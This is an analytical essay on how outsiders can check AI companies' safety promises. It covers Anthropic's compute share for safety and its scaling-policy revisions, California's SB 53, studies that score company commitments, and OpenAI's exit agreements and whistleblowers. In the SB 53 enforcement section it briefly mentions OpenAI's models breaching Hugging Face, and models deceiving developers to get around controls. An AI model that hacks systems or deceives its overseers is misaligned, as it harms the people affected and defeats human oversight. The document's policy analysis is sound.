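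*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), reports that Anthropic called the 6% figure conservative because it left out work that improved both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for Anthropic's safety classifiers. The company also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure its whole safety effort.

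The 6% is not directly comparable to the 1% to 2% in The New Yorker. Anthropic's figure covers safety work across the company, as a share of research compute alone. The New Yorker's sources described one team's share of OpenAI's compute about two years earlier. If Anthropic had divided by all its compute, including what it uses to serve customers, its percentage would have been lower.

Journalists have already disagreed about what a second number in the disclosure measures. IT Home reported that safety made up about 12% of the compute for research done by AI systems, while EconoTimes reported that research done by AI systems made up about 12% of all research compute. A reader who saw only one of the articles would have no reason to doubt it.

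One week is also a short sample. If safety research uses 6 of 100 units of compute and a training run using 40 units stops, the safety share rises from 6% to 10% (6 ÷ 60) without any increase in safety research. A company that could choose the week could pick one when the share was unusually high. Quarterly figures would make this harder and show whether the share was rising or falling.

Still, Anthropic's figure is better evidence than OpenAI's pledge. It covers compute that the company says it has already used, and Anthropic states the dates and the total used to calculate the share. The figure is also slightly embarrassing for a company known for safety, and a company inventing a number would probably have picked a higher one. But Anthropic has not promised to keep the share at 6% or above, so the company could cut it to 3% without breaking any commitment.

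*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Nobody outside the company has publicly verified its 6% figure yet. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could check the total against the chips' logs fairly easily, but they would also have to read enough of the projects to decide whether Anthropic had labelled them correctly.

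## Published safety policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and California's disclosure law

Anthropic has not promised to spend any particular share of its compute on safety, but it has made many other promises in its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. By December 2025, eleven other developers had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

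Outsiders can check a published policy, unlike a committee's votes, by comparing one version with the next. Anthropic keeps earlier versions on its website, with marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones. It has issued nine versions so far, five of them between February and July 2026. The comparisons show when Anthropic loosened or tightened a promise, but not whether it kept the promise.

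### The promise to pause

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 but kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

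In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and made the duty to delay depend on its competitors. Under the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
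| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that its risks are contained | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, delaying as needed |
| At least one competitor with such a model cannot show that it is safe | No duty to delay |

Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a real problem with any promise to stop alone. But the new terms let Anthropic continue when a careless competitor is close behind, whereas the 2023 promise would still have applied. Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest in that situation.

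The new promise is also harder to check. Before, an outsider could ask whether Anthropic had the safeguards it listed for a given level. Now the outsider must also know what evidence Anthropic has about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trustees cannot veto a change themselves. In February 2026 the trust had not yet elected a majority of the board.

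Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October share filing that the company would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Mowshowitz seems to have been too pessimistic, at least about short delays.

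But the delays don't show that the policy constrains Anthropic. Amodei described them as voluntary, and in April Anthropic had added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could pause even when the policy did not require it. The July version, which was still current two days after the announcement, has no rule for when the pause on releases should end, so outsiders will have no written standard for judging whether Anthropic resumes too early.

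### The testing schedule

The 2023 policy set numerical requirements that an outsider could have used to show that Anthropic had broken it. Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months, use 1% of compute to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms).

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of the letter of these rules in four ways:

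- It had finished its latest evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced some placeholder test tasks without updating the policy.
- Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk, but concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and that its policy needed "more flexibility". The new version lengthened the interval from three months to six and replaced the 1% and sixfold figures with general requirements. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and that the science was too immature to support a precise margin.

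These are sensible reasons, and a better test three days late is probably worth more than a rushed one on time. But readers could understand the lapse only because the policy had given a number to compare it with. The current policy sets no general testing interval. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months arguing that its models are safe enough.

Outsiders can't easily show that a company has broken a promise to make an argument, even when they can criticise the argument itself. METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. The policy sets no minimum standard for such an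 argument, so Anthropic had kept its promise even though METR considered the argument inadequate.

### Outside review and Anthropic's own breaches

Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Redactions count as significant if they prevent an outside reader from judging whether to agree with the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the trust and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) can each decide that redactions are significant.

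In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened this part of the policy by letting the trust request a review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped requiring that everyone with regular clearance see the full report and instead required that at least 200 employees see it, citing the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. Anthropic relies on these readers to object if the public version is misleading, so the change weakens an internal check, although 200 people is still a large group.

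Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the trust had not asked for a review of the August report and thinks it should ask for one next time. METR reviewed two sections anyway. For the first, on models that might act against their developer's wishes, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

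The second review showed how much the public report left out. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in the private version that it was plausible the overall speedup did exceed that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

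Doubling matters because it is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it concealed how close the company was to doubling.

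Anthropic promises less about reporting its own breaches of the policy. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. It must also commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, but it does not have to publish the result.

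Risk reports partly fill this gap, because Anthropic must use them to describe noteworthy departures from its previously described safeguards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's misuse classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. The disclosure is good evidence of candour, because a company that wanted only to look good would have been tempted to leave it out. But for eleven months, neither Anthropic nor outsiders knew that a safeguard was not working as described.

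### Which promises outsiders can check

| What the promise leaves behind | Example from the current policy | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A document | A risk report every three to six months | Whether it appeared, and how strong its public arguments are |
| A document | A notice of each redaction in the public report | Where Anthropic admits to removing something, but not what it removed |
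| A date | A risk analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model | Whether the analysis came out by release day |
| A date | A risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Very little, because the date of the decision is private |
| Nothing | A judgement by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that a risk assessment is adequate | Only the reasons Anthropic publishes |
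| Nothing | A promise to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | Nothing |

Outsiders can check whether a deadline was met only if they know when the period began. Anthropic published its August risk report on 14 August 2026, so anyone will be able to tell in mid-February 2027 whether the next one is on time.

A company that sets a public deadline may still be the one to judge whether it met the goal. Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026. Outsiders can see that Anthropic declared success early, but Anthropic itself made the comparison behind that claim.

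The policy's most consequential judgement is whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for automated research, because crossing it can trigger the duties to delay and to commission an outside review. Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. For example, if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

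Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The change took effect on 8 July, one week before the August report's assessment date for the company's models. Anthropic published the change with an explanation, and four months later it declared that it had met the narrower definition. Both facts count against the suspicion that it moved the threshold to avoid crossing it.

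*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic made that declaration on 10 November in an amendment to its share filing, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only the policy page could have missed it. On 9 November, Anthropic had written that it believed, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

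Both statements can be true, but together they make it unclear whether Anthropic must now commission an outside review. The policy requires one when a *model* crosses the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that no existing model has. Outsiders also can't check the forecasts behind the declaration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

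### What California's law requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

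California's law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the text METR quotes. The framework describes, among other things, how the developer sets risk thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside assessors and makes sure that its staff follow the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

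When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

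Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

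The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that:

- fails to publish or submit a required document, or to report an incident
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- breaks its own framework

A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty of $1 million is small, even for a company that only just counts as large, for which it is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, and these employees may be the attorney general's best source of evidence that a company has broken its framework.

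California's disclosure law, SB 53, doesn't necessarily make every promise in a published policy legally binding. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the policy, the attorney general probably could not penalise the company for breaking its compliance framework. A misleading claim in either document about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could still violate the law.

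Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 lost some of its provisions after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, 2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those New York and Illinois have since passed, which also cover safety frameworks and incident reports.

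### Enforcement so far

No court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that its framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

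The law did not cover the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

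The duty to follow a framework may be more useful because it does not depend on an incident. If the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the attorney general could ask whether OpenAI broke the law by restarting Astra's training without the update it had promised.

### What Europe's regulators see

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives regulators much more information than it gives the public. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework within five business days of adopting or updating it. They must also send reports of serious incidents and a detailed report on the risks of each covered model, normally by the time they release it. The public gets only summaries of the frameworks and model reports, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the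 risks. The code also requires signatories to give the staff who manage these risks appropriate resources, including computing power. A European official could therefore ask how much computing power safety teams get, which OpenAI has never disclosed, but the public might not learn the answer.

### Do penalties make promises vaguer?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. This applies even to a company that means well. Suppose it has a 10% chance of missing each quarterly testing deadline, because of staff shortages or a faulty test. The chance of missing at least one of the eight deadlines in two years is:

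1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

A company that promised only to test "regularly" would almost never be in breach. (The 10% is an illustration.)

Anthropic's revisions support part of this objection. After missing its own deadline in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval and removed other numbers. But California had no such law then, and nobody could fine Anthropic for breaking its promises, so precise promises must have become inconvenient for some reason other than SB 53's penalties.

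SB 53 seems unlikely to be the main cause of the February 2026 revision, although the law had taken effect less than two months earlier. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a response to what it had learned from more than two years of using the policy, and the company's separate compliance framework already reduced its legal exposure. That separation is a drawback of enforcement, though, because the public must now work out which of a company's promises the law covers.

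Anthropic's policy has become less precise about what safeguards must achieve and more precise about procedure, such as how many employees must see a report and how soon an analysis must appear. Outsiders can check some of these procedures more easily. But Anthropic could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model, which is the means–ends gap that Bromley and Powell described.

Other developers' wording can make even a numerical threshold unenforceable. xAI's policy emphasises quantitative benchmarks more than most, but METR quotes xAI as saying that it "may utilize" these thresholds and procedures. That wording also predates SB 53.

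Legal liability can also make a company more candid. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in Anthropic's share filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November it disclosed that it had met the threshold. US courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had occurred, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to be specific.

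The difference may be that securities law penalises companies for leaving out important facts, while SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework applies only to what the company chose to put in it. California could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices the state still faces. The EU code already requires signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, while SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's thresholds. A developer could still satisfy the EU rule with a tier so high that no model would reach it for years.

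## Scoring companies on public evidence: the White House commitments study

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The government created no system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

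### How the researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a word-for-word excerpt from the pledge. A company received one point or none for each indicator.

The researchers used only material the companies had released themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies. They ignored leaks and press coverage because they thought it fairer to let each company control its own score. After collecting the main documents by hand, they ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, about each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They then read the documents it linked to.

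Two of the researchers scored each combination separately, giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", but two people awarding points at random at the study's average rate would agree about half the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is roughly 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement arose because the commitments were ambiguous.

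| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing by simulated attack (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

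Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which the researchers did not believe built frontier models. The average is 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks because the commitment did not apply to it, and 17% if it gets zero.

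The watermarking score is also high partly because of the scoring rules. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that generate audio or images but still received all four points. Without those four indicators, Nvidia's score would fall from 50% (15 of 30) to 42% (11 of 26).

### From a pledge to a score

Most of the 30 indicators concern testing, reporting or research. One that directly concerns power inside the company comes from the seventh commitment, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The pledge does not define a trust and safety team or what would count as empowering one.

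Wang and colleagues therefore wrote their own test. To pass, a company had to name such a team explicitly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both.

Only Google and Inflection passed. Google had made its trust and safety team's assessments part of its pre-launch process. Inflection had written that its safety team could use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

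OpenAI received no point. The researchers noted that it had formed its Safety and Security Committee but found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Yet by the cut-off date the committee already had the authority to delay launches. The score follows the pledge's wording but is a poor guide to whether anyone at OpenAI could resist a risky decision.

Inflection's point has the opposite weakness. It rests on a 2023 document that was still public, but the team it described may no longer have existed in that form, since Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. When MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories that year how they had kept their commitments, only Inflection did not answer.

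### What a zero means

A zero could mean that a company did not follow a practice, followed it without publishing evidence, or published evidence that the researchers missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. They also found that companies often removed old documents or buried important ones deep in their websites.

If the researchers find everything that a company publishes and the company publishes nothing false, its expected score is:

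score = share of practices followed × share of those practices documented

Suppose one company follows 90% of the practices and documents half of those it follows, while another follows 50% and documents 90% of those. Both score 45%, so an outsider who sees only the score can't tell that the first company is much more careful.

A zero is also much stronger evidence of inaction for some indicators than for others. Suppose 90% of companies that test their models for severe dangers would publish the results, because customers and governments want them. If a company has published nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and an observer's confidence that it ran the tests would fall from 50% to about 9%.

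Now suppose that only 20% of companies with a programme for catching disloyal employees would describe it publicly, because doing so might help a thief. The ratio is then 0.8, and a company's silence lowers confidence that it has a programme only from 50% to about 44%. Both examples use illustrative percentages and assume that companies without the practice never publish evidence of it. Eleven companies may have scored zero on protecting model weights partly because they kept such details private. IBM and Nvidia, for example, offered related security services to customers but did not clearly disclose that they used them on their own models.

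The researchers defend their choice on the grounds that the companies had made high-profile commitments and spoken in favour of transparency. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, promised disclosure. It accounts for seven of the indicators, and a company that published nothing broke that promise. On the other 23 indicators, the score measures disclosure and conduct together.

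The average of 53.3% is therefore best read as a rough measure of the verification gap. Outsiders could find evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised, and points for commitments that did not apply inflated even that figure. Companies may have kept promises for which outsiders found no evidence. The average also describes companies as they were two years ago. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and suggest that companies report their progress after six months.

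### A second opinion from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Four companies appear in both studies.

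| Company | White House study | AI Safety Index (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 76.7% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) |

The two studies rank these companies in the same order, except on whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. They differ much more on how good the companies are. Wang and colleagues gave points for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even when a company also did something contradictory. Meta, for instance, received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The institute's experts asked whether a company's practices were good enough, and usually decided they weren't.

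The studies also use different evidence. The institute accepts press reports, which can show that a company isn't doing what its documents say. It found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but judged that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, only the policy would have counted.

*OpenAI Report Card* rates one company, OpenAI, against its agreement with California's attorney general, citing public documents and press reports. It finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The institute's C for OpenAI's governance and accountability may have little to do with the board, since three of the four indicators in that area concern whistleblowing.

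Agreement between raters is weaker evidence when they share people or sources. The institute's panel includes the founder of Encode, one of the two groups behind the coalition's review of OpenAI's 20 concessions. The institute also borrows indicators and evidence on safety policies from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members share strong concerns about advanced AI. It also quotes Mistral, the French developer that came last, objecting that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

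Readers can check the White House study more easily than the index because Wang and colleagues published a reason for each of their 480 scores. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C on the index reflects agreement among the experts or an average of very different grades.

### Asking the companies

The institute's index is the only one of the three ratings that uses a company questionnaire. Its 35 questions cover matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing procedures and the terms on which outsiders test models. The institute cannot verify the answers and must assume that official reports are truthful.

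Five of the nine companies answered in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They also took the top five places. Answering may have raised their grades, because it gave the experts more evidence and taking part is one of the indicators. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to describe them.

The previous year's results suggest that a company can get a good grade without answering. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) without answering, while xAI answered and came fourth. In 2026 xAI failed to answer for the first time, and it fell to seventh as its score dropped from 1.23 to 0.65. Not answering may explain part of the fall, but the experts also gave xAI an F for current harms, which depends largely on safety benchmarks and reported incidents. The Future of Life Institute admits that poor transparency is difficult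 to distinguish from poor practice.

### Cheap ways to score well

Companies can satisfy some indicators with very little effort. All 16 companies in the White House study received a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined the same government-run consortium. Only seven received the next point, for belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information about risks.

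Stability AI received the point for outside red-teaming by taking part in a public contest in 2023. Microsoft received none because it had not made clear whether outside experts had tested its models. A company could have raised its score by entering a contest, without changing how it tested its models before release.

A company could also have raised its score by publishing a few statements. IBM's score would have risen from 53.3% to 63.3% if it had convincingly described three practices for protecting its model weights. The higher score would have been more accurate if IBM already followed those practices, but the researchers would have had no way to tell whether it did.

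The Future of Life Institute's index has similar weaknesses. Five of its ten indicators on information sharing concern whether a company has signed a pledge, endorsed a statement or submitted a form. The institute also advises each company on improving its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of this advice, such as telling xAI to build a substantial safety team, would require significant spending. But a company advised to publish a whistleblowing policy could do so in a week and then ignore the policy.

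The leading companies' grades fit this concern about gaming. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored between B- and B+ for sharing information, but no better than D+ for preparing for extreme future risks. The gap could also exist because controlling very advanced AI is much harder than publishing documents.

### Have ratings changed what companies do?

The clearest change is that more companies now answer the institute's survey. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that three of seven did so in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight had by December. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part "shows that they care". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and answering a survey is weak evidence that a company has changed anything else.

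The top companies' scores changed little between July 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's rose from 2.64 to 2.66 and OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.28, while Meta's rose from 1.06 to 1.32. These small gains may not reflect better conduct, because the institute had changed some indicators and added a panel member. Ratings have also not made the industry more open overall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

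Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of an older index that rates technology companies on human rights. The study, based on internal documents and interviews with companies and campaigners, found that the index gave social movements useful information. That is a benefit even if no company changed its conduct, but the finding does not show that any did.

Defenders of ratings can reply that extra disclosure is useful even when a company's only motive is to improve its score. Once the company has described a practice in writing, employees can contradict the description and journalists can ask about it. In California, the company can also be penalized for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This reply is persuasive only when the company has to disclose something specific.

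Raters can therefore make gaming harder by asking for details. In 2026 the institute began asking companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. A company can no longer get full credit for an "independent" test without describing its relationship with the evaluator, who would know if the company lied about it.

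## Evidence from employees: OpenAI's exit agreements and later whistleblowers

Employees can see much that companies leave out of their public documents, such as committee minutes, compute budgets and skipped tests. Former employees supplied most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's compute pledge. But people speak only if they can bear the consequences, and for about five years OpenAI's exit agreements made those consequences severe.

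### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it. People who leave a company usually expect to keep their vested equity. But on 17 May 2024, in a report that Willison (2024) quotes, Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

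Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the company's exit agreement when he left in 2024. He risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

The day after Vox's report, Sam Altman replied in a post, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so but said he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

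Vox then published documents that made these explanations harder to believe. Kwon himself had signed a separation letter, quoted by the blogger Hasnain, that told a departing employee to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days "in order to retain" vested units. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Those papers gave the company sweeping power over former employees' equity. Gizmodo took the signatures as a sign that Altman had known about the threat, but they prove only that he approved the documents, which he may not have read closely.

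On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Outsiders could not easily confirm how far the release went, because anyone still bound by the agreement could not safely say so.

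Altman's point that OpenAI never took back any equity may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out.

### How much silence shows

Before May 2024, an outsider might have been reassured that so few former employees accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments. Suppose that a company has broken a commitment and that 20 people know. If each has a 10% chance of saying so in public, the chance that nobody does is:

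0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If a threat to their savings cuts each person's chance to 1%, the figure becomes:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

If nobody would falsely accuse a company that had kept its commitment, an observer who started out 50% confident in the company would become about 89% confident after hearing nothing in the first case, but only about 55% confident in the second. These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation treats the 20 people as deciding independently. In practice they watch one another, so their silence is even weaker evidence that the company kept its commitment.

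Outsiders could not easily avoid this mistake with OpenAI, because employees could not disclose that the agreement existed. An outsider in 2023 would probably have assumed that employees risked fairly little by speaking, and so would have taken much more reassurance from their silence than it justified.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. They asked developers to make four commitments:

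- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other benefits
- to give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let them raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed

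The last demand is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that employees should try an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until then. A company could object that each employee would decide whether the process was adequate, and that nobody can take back a secret once it is out. Having an independent organisation to report to would ease this problem, because employees would no longer have to choose between trusting the company and telling the public.

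Time counted 11 signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 were anonymous, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. So current OpenAI staff apparently still thought it risky to speak, even though the company had withdrawn its threat to their equity 12 days earlier.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI had an anonymous integrity hotline. That meets at most part of the second demand, because a company hotline does not by itself put employees in touch with a regulator, and callers have to take the company's word that it cannot identify them.

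### Dismissals in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. OpenAI said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an accusation she denies. According to TechSpot, the company says the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

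Neither the complaint against Beiermeister nor OpenAI's evidence for it is public. Sayidali and colleagues point out that she lost her job within weeks of objecting, but the timing is weak evidence of retaliation. Someone in charge of product policy probably objects to launches often, so a dismissal for any reason might have come soon after an objection.

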